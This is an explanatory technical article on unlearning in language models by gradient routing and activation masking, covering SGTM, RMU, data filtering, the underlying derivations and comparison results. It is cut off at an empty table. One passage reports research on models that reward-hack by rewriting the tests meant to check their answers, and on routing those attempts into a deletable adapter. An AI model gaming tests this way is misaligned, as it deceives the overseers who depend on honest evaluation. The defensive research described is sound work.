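# Unlearning in language models by routing gradients or masking activations on forget data

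## Unlearning, and what it means to route a training example

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a trained model learned from its training data while keeping everything else. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) traces the early interest in it to privacy law. Interest later spread to removing knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. Most unlearning methods work on a finished model, but a smaller family works during training. These methods send the examples marked for forgetting through an altered path in the network, so that what the model learns from them collects in a known group of parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts), which the developer then deletes. Routing a training example here means deciding which part of the network may learn from it.

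The examples whose content the model should lose form the forget set, and those whose content it should keep form the retain set. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual ideal in formal terms. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data, $\mathcal{D}_f$ for the forget set, $\mathcal{D}_r = \mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_f$ for the retain set, and $\mathcal{A}$ for the learning algorithm that turns data into parameters. Exact unlearning means arriving at

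$$\theta_{\text{retr}} = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_r),$$

the parameters of a model retrained without the forget set. Such a model may still know some of what the forget set contains, since a retain document can state the same fact or make it easy to infer. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so researchers usually settle for an approximation and judge it by indirect scores: how badly the model does on forget data, and how well on the rest. Sometimes they know the target without retraining anything. The WMDP benchmark of Li and colleagues consists of 4,157 four-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) accordingly takes 25%, the score of random guessing, as the mark that an unlearned model should not exceed.

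### How a model picks up a fact

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position gives a probability to every token that could come next. *Forget What Comes Next* has a homely example of something to forget: that a certain person's father was a florist and the mother a game developer. Suppose the training text runs "her father worked as a florist". After "worked as a", the model gives "florist" some probability $p$, and the loss at that position is $-\ln p$. A probability of one in a thousand costs 6.9, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.11. The next-token loss on a text of $N$ predicted tokens is the average of these costs:

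$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i).$$

Training repeats a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the text enters the first layer, each later layer transforms the output of the one below, and the last layer outputs the probabilities used to compute the loss. The backward pass works down from the loss through the layers and computes a gradient for each parameter. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimiser then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough of these steps on the biography, "florist" becomes a likely prediction.

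Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each token has a vector of numbers that passes up the stack, and each block reads this vector and adds something to it. A block has two parts. The first, attention, consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head lets a position draw information from earlier positions, so the vector at "worked as a" can include whose father the sentence is about. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. A matrix called the up-projection maps the vector to a much wider layer of hidden units, a nonlinear function acts on these, and a second matrix, the down-projection, maps the result back to the original width. Each hidden unit therefore has its own incoming and outgoing weights. If a unit's value is zero, its outgoing weights contribute nothing, so hidden units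 are convenient to set aside and later remove, as are attention heads.

Pretraining trains a model from random initial weights on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific body of text, and may change all the weights or only a few. An adapter is a small set of new weights that a developer attaches to the model and trains while the old weights stay frozen. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. *ReGRA* (2026) describes the standard initialisation, in which the input-side factor $A$ starts random and the output-side factor $B$ starts at zero. The product is then zero, so the model begins fine-tuning with exactly its old behaviour. Removing the adapter after fine-tuning restores that behaviour.

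Routing a training example is different from the routing in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has several MLPs, called experts, where an ordinary transformer has one, and a small learned component, the router, chooses which experts process each token. The router learns whatever assignment lowers the loss, so an expert need not correspond to any topic a person could name. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) routes text about virology into a virology module without a learned router. The label on the training text determines which module learns from it.

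### Filtering the data, or repairing the model

Data filtering is the more direct of the two established approaches. The developer uses a keyword search or a classifier to find the forget documents, removes them, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. With perfect labels, this achieves the ideal defined above, so researchers use filtering as their standard of comparison.

Labels are far from perfect, though. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a published classifier for hazardous biology. When it is set to catch 98% of the relevant documents, only 44% of the documents it marks are relevant, and filtering with it discards more than 8% of the training data. A more lenient setting would let more forget documents through, and the model would learn from them. Filtering also yields only one model per training run. A developer who wants a model trained on virology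 for virologists, one trained on cybersecurity for security researchers, and one trained on neither for the public has to train three times, which Roland and colleagues regard as prohibitive at the scale of the largest models. Applying filtering to an existing model means retraining it from scratch.

The other established approach changes the finished model. Its crudest version trains the model to raise the loss on the forget set, with ordinary training on retain data alongside to limit the damage. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) gives the common form of the objective as $-\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda \mathcal{L}_r$, where $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $\mathcal{L}_r$ are the next-token losses on forget and retain data and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Raising the loss does not reverse the steps by which training lowered it.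 According to a survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), models also spread their knowledge over many parameters that serve several contexts at once, and raising the forget loss without restraint can wreck the model's general ability.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is gentler and very widely used. It aims at the vectors inside the network and leaves the output probabilities to follow. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives its objective, which, averaged over tokens $t$, is

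$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2}_{\text{forget term}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2}_{\text{retain term}}.$$

Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the vector that the model being fine-tuned produces for token $t$ at a chosen layer, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same vector in a frozen copy of the original model, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction fixed at the start, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants the developer chooses. Fine-tuning on this objective changes some of the lower layers. On retain text, these layers learn to keep producing their original outputs. On the biography with the florist, they learn to push every token's vector toward the same meaningless vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$, which leaves the layers above without useful input. Once a prompt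 contains a concept from the forget set, the representations of all later tokens in the prompt are corrupted too. The objective doesn't require the weights that stored the fact to lose it, and a little fine-tuning on forget text often brings the knowledge back.

### Set aside, steer, delete

The alternative is to train the model so that the knowledge sits in a part that can be removed later. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, call their version Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it by training a 28-million-parameter transformer from scratch on children's stories. The forget set was every story containing "forest", "tree" or "woodland" or their plurals, a fifth of the data. To expand the model, they added randomly initialised units to certain layers. During training, they reduced the learning rate of the original units in those layers on selected tokens of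 the forget stories, in some cases to below zero, so that the new units did most of the learning there. They then deleted the new units and very briefly fine-tuned the model on retain stories to repair the damage from the deletion.

The forget parameters are the weights set aside to learn from forget examples and then be deleted. The weights that stay are the retained parameters. Ablation means deleting the forget parameters or, equivalently, setting them to zero. A developer can reserve part of the network as forget parameters without adding any weights. For example, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model from scratch on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each block for biology.

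Training examples can be routed in the forward pass or the backward pass. Activation masking sets chosen hidden units to zero in the forward pass for chosen examples, which changes the network's output and therefore the loss and the gradients. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged and restricts which parameters each example can update. Published methods often combine the two. For example, Shilov and colleagues block updates to the retained parameters on forget examples, and switch off the forget parameters in the forward pass on retain examples so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

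The advantage over filtering is that the model trains on everything and one run yields two models: a full one before ablation, which a developer could offer to trusted users, and a restricted one after. Forget examples that nobody labelled may also be learned largely in the forget parameters. However, the method makes the training run more complicated and usually reduces general capability somewhat.

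### Three situations, three procedures

How much ablation can remove depends on what the retained parameters knew before routing started.

Routing is easiest to reason about when a model is trained from scratch with later removal in mind. Before training, no weight encodes anything about the florist. If every document that reveals the father's trade updates only the forget parameters, the retained parameters never encode it, and after ablation the model can do little better than guess. Most of the direct evidence on routing comes from this setting. Besides the experiments already described, Roland and colleagues pretrained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

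Far more people fine-tune models than pretrain them, and the material they want to forget may be in the fine-tuning data. A company might adapt an open model to its customer correspondence and later want to remove certain customers' details. It can freeze the pretrained weights and train new adapters, one to keep and one to discard. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind, GRAFT, to remove an unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge. Their models learned by trial and reward, and some of them picked up reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a trick, such as rewriting the test meant to check the answer. When a monitor flagged an attempt as a hack, only the forget adapter learned from it; unflagged attempts updated both adapters. The reasoning for models trained from scratch also applies here,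 as long as the pretrained model did not already have what the forget adapter is meant to catch.

Training separate forget parameters on a text and then deleting them doesn't remove what the model had already learned in pretraining, which often includes the facts to be forgotten. Suppose a pretrained model reads a biography and already gives "florist" a probability of 0.9 as the father's trade. A developer adds forget parameters, freezes everything else and trains on the biography. The loss at that word is only 0.11, so there is little left to learn, and the new parameters perhaps raise the probability to 0.99. When the developer deletes them, it returns to 0.9. If the developer instead trains the new parameters to make "florist" improbable, the probability may fall to 0.01 while they are attached, but deleting them still returns it to 0.9. Both attempts fail because restricting updates only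 controls where new learning goes, and the old learning stays in the frozen weights.

To remove knowledge of this third kind, a method has to change the retained parameters, either by moving the knowledge into something deletable or by damaging it in place, as RMU tries to do. Redirection for Erasing Memory, a 2025 method by Schoepf and colleagues, aims to do the first. According to a brief description by Shilov and colleagues, it works after training and gathers the unwanted knowledge step by step in newly added neurons. A single job can involve both problems. If a virology paper in a fine-tuning set contains one finding that is new to the model and a lot of textbook material that is not, discarding the forget adapter will remove the finding and leave the textbook material.

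### Where the idea came from

Neural networks with separate parts for separate jobs are decades old, but the work leading to routing for removal is recent. DEMix, which Gururangan and colleagues published in 2021, sorts a language model's training text by domain and gives each domain its own expert in every layer. According to Cloud and colleagues, switching off one expert approximates a model that never trained on that domain. Roland and colleagues found that DEMix did poorly when some domains had much less text than others, because the experts share too little and each had to learn the basics of language from its own domain's text. Example-tied dropout (2023) tied each training example to a few hidden units of its own that could be dropped later. Gradient routing (2024) let the whole network take part in every prediction while the forget examples updated only a part of it. In 2025, Schoepf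 and colleagues worked on models that had already finished training, while Shilov and colleagues refined the mask for pretraining and tested it against badly labelled data. In 2026, Roland and colleagues scaled removable modules to 5 billion parameters, still training from scratch, and Ward and colleagues applied routing to the fine-tuning of pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters.

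## What each mask does to outputs and gradients

A developer who wants a forget example to update only the forget parameters can use one of three masks. Activation masking zeroes hidden units before the network makes its prediction. Activation-gradient masking leaves the prediction unchanged and blocks the gradient at those same units during the backward pass. Parameter-gradient masking runs both passes in full, then discards the gradients of the weights that should not change. The masks differ in what the forget units learn and in what gradient reaches the layers below. Under activation-gradient masking, the forget example still updates some retained parameters.

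Take one MLP layer with input vector $x$. Hidden unit $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$ (its share of the up-projection), a bias $b_j$ and outgoing weights $v_j$ (its share of the down-projection). The layer computes

$$h_j = \phi(w_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad y = \sum_j h_j v_j + c,$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function and $c$ is an output bias that belongs to no unit in particular. Write $\delta = \partial L/\partial y$ for the gradient that arrives from above, and $\phi'_j$ for the slope of $\phi$ at unit $j$. The chain rule then gives

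$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = h_j\,\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = \delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = v_j \cdot \delta,$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (v_j \cdot \delta)\,\phi'_j\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sum_j (v_j \cdot \delta)\,\phi'_j\, w_j.$$

The gradient on a unit's outgoing weights depends on the unit's value $h_j$ and on $\delta$, but not on $\partial L/\partial h_j$. The gradient on $x$ is a sum over all the units, and it is the only gradient this layer passes to the lower layers.

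Now let $R$ be the set of retained units and let a forget example come in. Activation masking sets $h_j = 0$ for every $j$ in $R$ before computing $y$, so the output shrinks to the forget units' contribution plus $c$. Activation-gradient masking computes $y$ as usual and sets $\partial L/\partial h_j = 0$ for every $j$ in $R$ during the backward pass, which also removes everything the chain rule derives from that quantity. Parameter-gradient masking computes every gradient above correctly and then sets those of $w_j$, $b_j$ and $v_j$ to zero for $j$ in $R$, along with that of $c$ if the developer counts $c$ as retained. For the model as a whole, a plain gradient step with this mask is

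$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\bigl(m \odot \nabla L(\theta_t)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ holds a one or a zero for each weight, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) gives the same formula for SalUn, a method that edits a finished model, and points out that the mask leaves the loss function alone and only determines which entries of the gradient may update the model. SalUn picks the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. In routing, the developer assigns the weights beforehand and switches $m$ from one example to the next.

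### The routed derivative

Cloud and colleagues state gradient routing as a change to the chain rule itself. They treat the network and its loss as a graph in which every weight and every intermediate value is a node, with an edge from each node to the values computed directly from it (its children). For training example $z_i$, the developer puts a number $\alpha^i_{(s,u)}$ on the edge from node $s$ to its child $u$. The routed derivative, marked with a tilde, starts at the loss with the value 1 and works down:

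$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial s} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{child}(s)} \alpha^i_{(s,u)}\; \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\; \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial s}.$$

The last factor is the ordinary derivative of $u$ with respect to $s$. If every $\alpha$ equals 1, the rule is ordinary backpropagation. If $\alpha$ is 0 on an edge, no gradient passes through that edge to the node just below it or to anything further down. The forward pass doesn't use the $\alpha$ values.

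Activation-gradient masking puts a zero on the edge from a retained hidden unit to the output, but leaves open the separate edge from that unit's outgoing weights to the output. Parameter-gradient masking puts zeros on the edges that leave the weights. Nothing lies below a weight, so each zero affects only that weight. In an appendix, Cloud and colleagues note that such masks amount to choosing a learning rate for each weight and each example. Activation masking isn't a form of gradient masking, because it changes the forward pass.

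According to Cloud and colleagues, the main gain from gradient routing is that a network can compute with units without training them. Retained units can help predict the forget text while only the forget units learn from it. Under activation masking, a zeroed unit neither helps predict the text nor learns from it.

Their implementation, in the programming library PyTorch, comes down to one line, which the code runs after each layer:

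`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's output, and `mask` has an entry for every unit of every example in the batch. `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes the backward pass treat them as constants. In the forward pass, the two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask contains. In the backward pass, the detached term contributes nothing, so the gradient with respect to `act` is the incoming gradient times `mask`, which keeps the gradient where the entry is 1 and removes it where the entry is 0. The masks cover only a few layers' activations, so the extra multiplications add very little computation compared with the matrix products.

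The mask doesn't have to lie between 0 and 1. At $-0.75$, the forward value is still $-0.75\,a + 1.75\,a = a$, but the gradient is reversed and scaled to three quarters of its size. Cloud and colleagues used this value on the original units in the first five of the eight blocks of their children's-story model, which they trained from scratch. They also set the mask token by token. "Tree", which occurs only in forget stories, got the full $-0.75$, while "the", which is common everywhere, got 1. "Bird", which is about four times as frequent in forget stories as in retain stories, got a blend of the two, roughly 0.27. With token masking, unlike document masking, part of the gradient from a masked position can still reach the units at full strength, because attention carries it to earlier positions where the mask may be 1.

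### A layer small enough to work by hand

Consider a layer with one retained unit, one forget unit and no biases, and let $\phi$ leave positive numbers as they are. The input is $x = 1$. The retained unit has input weight 1 and output weight 1, and the forget unit has 0.5 and 0.5. The hidden values are therefore 1 and 0.5, and the output is

$$y = 1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25.$$

The target is 2 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-2)^2$, so $\delta = y - 2 = -0.75$. A negative gradient means raising the quantity would lower the loss, so the optimiser raises it. The table shows the results for this example, used as a forget example, under ordinary training and under each mask. Its last two rows give the output for the same input after one plain gradient step of size 0.4, with $x$ held at 1.

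| | Ordinary training | Parameter-gradient masking | Activation-gradient masking | Activation masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output $y$ | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient on the output, $\delta$ | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.75 |
| Gradient on retained input weight | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient on retained output weight | −0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Gradient on forget input weight | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.875 |
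| Gradient on forget output weight | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.875 |
| Gradient passed down to $x$ | −0.9375 | −0.9375 | −0.1875 | −0.4375 |
| Output after the step, both units on | 2.11 | 1.42 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Output after the step and ablation | 1.69 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Before the step, the retained unit alone contributed 1.0, so an output of 1.0 after ablation means the retained weights learned nothing from the forget example.

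For given weights, gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged, so a forget example yields the same prediction, loss and $\delta$ as in ordinary training. The update still changes the model, and under parameter-gradient masking the complete layer's output rises from 1.25 to 1.42. Activation masking computes the loss of a smaller network in which only the forget unit contributes to the output, so its $\delta$ is more than twice as large. If training continued on this one example until the loss was zero, the forget unit would learn to output 2 by itself under activation masking, and the complete layer would output 3. Under parameter-gradient masking, the forget unit would learn to output only the missing 1, and the complete layer would output 2. The ablated layer outputs 1.0 either way, so the difference matters mostly to a developer who also wants to use the complete model.

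### Where forget data leaks in

Activation-gradient masking still lets the retained output weight change, from 1 to 1.3. The mask is applied at the hidden unit, so it blocks only the gradients below that unit. The output weight is above it, and its gradient is still the product of the unit's unchanged value of 1 and the unchanged $\delta$. If very small steps are repeated until the layer fits the target, this weight ends at about 1.42, so more than half of the original gap of 0.75 is closed by changing a weight that ablation doesn't remove.

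In a language model, outgoing weights can store information. If a retained unit already responds to text about somebody's occupation, changing its outgoing weights is enough to make the model favour "florist". Shilov and colleagues identify two channels through which forget data can affect retained weights in the 2024 method: the open down-projections, and the layers that Cloud and colleagues left unmasked, which learn from forget examples as usual.

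Blocking the signal also affects the layers below. Activation-gradient masking doesn't change the forward pass, so raising $x$ by 0.1 would still raise the output by 0.125, and the true gradient on $x$ is $-0.9375$. The lower layers receive only a fifth of that, $-0.1875$. They might tolerate a weaker gradient, but its sign can also be wrong. If the forget unit's output weight is $-0.5$, the output is 0.75 and the true gradient on $x$ is again $-0.9375$, but the masked gradient is $+0.3125$. A lower layer that follows it will reduce $x$ when only a larger $x$ would lower the loss. The sign is also wrong in the original example if the retained unit has a mask weight of $-0.75$, which passes $+0.375$ down. In a transformer the distortion is partial, because the signal also travels down through each token's vector, bypassing the MLP. Still, Shilov and colleagues attribute the method's disruptive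 effect on training to this change in all the remaining gradients. Activation masking passes down a correct gradient, but for the smaller network's loss.

Parameter-gradient masking passes the full gradient down, so the lower layers need masking too. Suppose $x$ is the product of an unmasked weight of 1 and an input of 1. The same step of 0.4 raises that weight to 1.375, and the ablated layer outputs 1.375 instead of 1.0, even though neither of its retained weights has changed. Shilov and colleagues therefore mask every transformer block. In the lower blocks, the full gradient then updates only the forget parameters, which can learn features that the forget parameters higher up will use.

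### Does activation masking leave the down-projection open?

In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues write that activation masking, like the 2024 method, does not block forget updates to the down-projection layers, which they list as the output matrices of the MLP and attention and their biases. In the worked example, however, the zeroed unit's output weight gets no gradient, because its gradient is the unit's value times $\delta$, or $0 \times (-1.75) = 0$.

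The statement does hold for the biases. The gradient on the output bias $c$ is $\delta$, whatever the hidden units do. If the example includes an unmasked bias that starts at 0, one step under activation masking raises the bias to 0.7, and the ablated layer outputs 1.7. Under activation-gradient masking, the bias rises to 0.3 and the ablated output is 1.6. With an unmasked bias, activation masking therefore leaks more than activation-gradient masking in this example, because its $\delta$ is much larger.

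A mask keeps a unit's outgoing weights from learning from a forget example only if it makes the unit's output exactly zero. If a developer zeroes the unit's incoming weights but keeps its bias, the output is $h_j = \phi(b_j)$, which is usually not zero, so the outgoing weights still learn from the example. The same happens if the unit's whole input is zeroed but its activation function is one like the logistic sigmoid, which turns 0 into 0.5. Masks usually set the output itself to zero, and in that case the appendix overstates the leak.

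Placement also matters for gradient masks, because a mask affects the gradients of weights below it but not those above. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model from scratch and masked the vectors that leave layers 6 to 18, after the down-projections. At positions where the next token was "California", the mask let gradients through only one entry of each vector. The down-projections in those layers were below the mask, so only their weights that write into that entry learned from those positions.

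### Switching the forget parameters off on retain examples

The masks described so far act on forget examples, but retain examples can also cause a problem. If the small layer receives a retain example with input 1 and target 1, the retained unit alone outputs 1, so the ablated layer would already be right. With the forget unit attached, the output is 1.25, and training pushes it down. After one update with step size 0.4, both retained weights have fallen to 0.9, and the ablated layer outputs 0.81. The retained weights have adjusted to the forget unit, although no forget example updated them.

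*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) analyses a simplified layer in which one memorised example updates only its own block of weights and all other examples update only the rest, so the link from that example to its answer is stored only in its block. This is not enough for exact unlearning, the goal in that analysis, if the block also takes part in the forward pass on other examples, because it then alters their errors and therefore what the remaining weights learn.

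Retain-side masking removes this dependence by switching off the forget parameters in the forward pass on retain examples. It is activation masking with the forget and retain roles swapped. In the small layer, the output becomes 1, the loss is zero and no weights change. The output is changed intentionally, so that the loss measures the network that will remain after ablation. Cloud and colleagues did not use this mask. In their 700-million-parameter virology model, trained from scratch, ablation raised the loss on general web text from about 2.9 to 4.9, and they needed 32 steps of fine-tuning to recover.

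Shilov and colleagues combine retain-side masking with parameter-gradient masking and call the method Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They divide the training data into three groups by label confidence.

| Training data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Forget parameters | Retained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | Everything on | Zero the retained parameters' gradients | Updated | Not updated |
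| Labelled as retain | Forget parameters off | Ordinary | Not updated | Updated |
| Unlabelled | Everything on | Ordinary | Updated | Updated |

On retain examples, the forget parameters need no gradient mask. Their weights are set to zero in the forward pass, so their activations are also zero and no gradient reaches them. If a developer zeroes only the incoming weights, those weights can still receive a gradient through the outgoing weights.

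The labelled retain group can be small. In the Wikipedia runs, which start from random weights, the forget group was biology articles and the labelled retain group was a random 10% of everything else. The other 90% was unlabelled, so the network trained without its forget parameters on only a small part of the text. Roland and colleagues also train from scratch, but they keep their modules off for most general text. They occasionally switch a random one on so that the model works with modules on or off. On specialised text, they freeze the general weights for some of the updates, and the share of frozen updates controls how strictly the knowledge stays in its module.

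In SGTM, the forget parameters in an MLP are the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights of each forget unit. For a forget attention head, they are the matrices that compute its queries, keys and values, which determine the positions it attends to and the information it takes from them, and the rows of attention's output matrix that read from that head. The output biases of attention and the MLP are treated as retained. In the Wikipedia model, the forget parameters make up about 4.2 million, or 1.7%, of the total. Cloud and colleagues also tried attention heads but found that deleting them hurt performance on the retain set too much, so they used only MLP units.

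### What goes wrong in code

A training batch usually holds many examples, and the backward pass sums their gradients before the code receives them. Suppose a forget example contributes $-0.75$ to a retained weight's gradient and a retain example contributes $+0.2$. The weight should get only the $+0.2$, but the code receives the sum, $-0.55$. Keeping the sum includes the forget example's contribution, and zeroing it also removes the retain example's. Masks on activations avoid this problem because each example has its own activations and can have its own mask.

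For parameter-gradient masking, the simplest remedy is to fill each batch from only one group. Another is to run a separate backward pass for each group, mask each result and add the gradients together. A developer can also apply `detach()` to the retained weights themselves, for only the forget rows of the batch, so that the signal passes through the weights without updating them. If the forget set is small, single-group batching makes forget batches rare. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia tokens, which would mean about one biology batch in 27.

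The optimiser is a less obvious source of error. Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep a running average of past gradients, the momentum. Leaving out the corrections for the first few steps, AdamW updates a weight $\theta$ with gradient $g_t$ as follows:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\left(\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{s_t} + \epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right).$$

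Here $m_t$ is the momentum (not the mask), $s_t$ is a running average of squared gradients, $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero. Setting $g_t = 0$ removes only one of the terms that move the weight.

The effect of momentum depends on whether the mask is applied before or after the optimiser runs. If the code zeroes the gradient first, as Shilov and colleagues do, a retained weight still moves on a forget batch, but only because the running average contains gradients from earlier retain and unlabelled batches. If the code instead cancels the update after the optimiser runs, the forget gradient has already entered the average. At the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, which Shilov and colleagues also use, only a tenth of a gradient's effect occurs on the step where it is computed (treating $s_t$ as constant). The other nine tenths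 occur on later steps, when the mask is open.

Weight decay shrinks a weight even when its gradient is zero. Shilov and colleagues trained with a decay of 0.1 and, on Wikipedia, a peak learning rate of 0.006. At those settings, a weight whose gradient was always zero would shrink by 0.06% per step, or about 45% over 1,000 steps. In pretraining, few retained weights would go that long without a nonzero gradient. In fine-tuning, a developer may try to freeze the whole pretrained model by zeroing its gradients, but decay would still shrink the weights, though slowly at the much lower learning rates usual there. PyTorch's optimisers skip a weight matrix that has no gradient, but they still apply decay when the gradient is all zeros. A retained slice of a larger matrix can't be skipped on its own, so the developer has to store it as a separate matrix, or save it before each step and restore it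 afterwards.

Some parameters serve both sets and have no natural split. The largest such group is the embedding table, which holds a vector for every token. Shilov and colleagues treat it as retained by default, so forget examples don't update it, and a token that occurs only in forget text, such as the name of an obscure virus, never gets a vector trained on its own contexts. For their bilingual model, trained from scratch with English as the retain set and Spanish as the forget set, they let both languages update the table because Spanish has so many tokens of its own. Whatever the table learns from the Spanish stories remains after ablation. Their models also use the same table to compute output probabilities, so updates from forget examples can make a token more likely as well as change how the model represents it as input. The normalisation layers, which rescale the vectors inside each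 block, have a few trainable weights that SGTM also lets both sets update. These are too few to hold much, but a developer who needs strict isolation would have to freeze them on forget examples.

Most of these mistakes leave the loss curves looking normal, so comparing weights directly is a better check. Two copies start from the same saved model and optimiser state, with any deliberately shared weights frozen, and each trains on a different forget batch. Their retained weights should then agree exactly. Both copies next train on the same retain batch, with the forget parameters off, before a second comparison. A difference that appears only at the second comparison points to forget gradients stored in the momentum.

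## Which mask costs less retained capability

In a comparison by Shilov and colleagues of models trained from scratch on Wikipedia, parameter-gradient masking lost the least retained capability for a given amount of forgetting. Activation masking and activation-gradient masking also removed the target, but the resulting models were only about as good as one trained on filtered data and stopped early. On general knowledge, even SGTM, the parameter-gradient method, did somewhat worse than data filtering.

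### The Wikipedia comparison

The comparison uses the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models described earlier, with biology (3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens) as the forget set. All the models had the same training budget, and every mask reserved the same number of attention heads and hidden units. The labels came from Wikipedia's classifier, which scores each article on 64 topics. The researchers labeled each article with only its highest-scoring topic, so an article about a botanist's life might be labeled biography even if it contains a lot of biology.

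Shilov and colleagues measured the loss on three kinds of held-out articles: biology, related sciences (medicine and health, chemistry, earth and environment) and general knowledge (culture, geography, history and society). None of the three includes physics, mathematics or computing. They used two models trained on filtered data as references. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed the related sciences. Both models trained for as many steps as the others, with more of the remaining text replacing the removed articles.

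The masks compared were activation masking, the 2024 form of gradient routing (activation-gradient masking), full SGTM and two looser versions of SGTM. One looser version lets forget examples update the output matrices of attention and the MLP. The other also lets them update the rest of the attention weights and masks only the MLP's up-projection, making it similar to the method in *Memorization Sinks*.

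Ablation can leave some biology words with a probability far below chance, which inflates the forget loss even though a trivial adjustment would undo it. The researchers therefore trained one extra bias for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary before measuring any model, including the filtered ones. They trained these biases on the forget loss plus 100 times the retain loss, to recover as much forget performance as possible without hurting performance on the retain set.

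The results are trade-off curves, one per training run, with retain loss on the horizontal axis and forget loss on the vertical axis. Each curve starts at the top right because an untrained model predicts everything badly. During training, the curve moves left as the model gets better at predicting retain text, and usually down because the model also learns some of the forget material. At any given retain loss, the model with the higher curve has learned less of the forget material.

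A high final forget loss can be misleading on its own, because a badly trained model also does poorly on biology. How far a run gets along its curve of retain loss against forget loss also matters. Suppose a masked run ends with a retain loss of 3.0 and a forget loss of 4.0, and a filtered run passes through the same point halfway through training. The two methods have the same trade-off at that point, but the filtered model reached it with half the compute and can keep improving.

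| Method | Trade-off curve | Where the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Activation masking | About the same as the weak filter's | Short of the weak filter's endpoint |
| 2024 form of gradient routing | About the same as the weak filter's | Roughly where the weak filter was at 20% of training |
| Full SGTM | Above both filters | Slightly higher general loss than an ordinary model |
| SGTM, output matrices open | Below both filters | Lower retain loss than full SGTM |
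| SGTM, only the up-projection masked | Below both filters | Lower retain loss than full SGTM |

Full SGTM is the only mask in the comparison with a better trade-off than filtering. The looser versions of SGTM end with lower retain loss than the full one, but they leave more biology knowledge in the model, and both filters remove more of it at the same retain loss.

Shilov and colleagues also compared SGTM with the filters using articles on the military and warfare as the forget set, and SGTM again had the better trade-off and the higher final retain loss. When they trained a 64-million-parameter model from scratch on their bilingual children's stories, SGTM had a lower retain loss and a higher forget loss than the 2024 form at every labelling rate they tried.

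### From loss to compute penalty

Loss differences are hard to interpret because each further reduction takes more compute than the last. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained ordinary models of 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted a curve for each of the three test sets:

$$\ell = \alpha\, C^{-\beta},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. If the ordinary model ends with loss $\ell_0$ and the altered model with loss $\ell$, solving for compute gives

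$$\text{compute penalty} = 1 - \left(\frac{\ell_0}{\ell}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The penalty is the fraction of its training compute that the ordinary model could do without and still perform as well as the altered one. Small differences in loss become sizeable differences in penalty. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1, a loss 0.5% above the ordinary model's gives a penalty of about 5%, a loss 5% above it gives about 39%, and a loss 58% above it gives about 99%.

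| Test set | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
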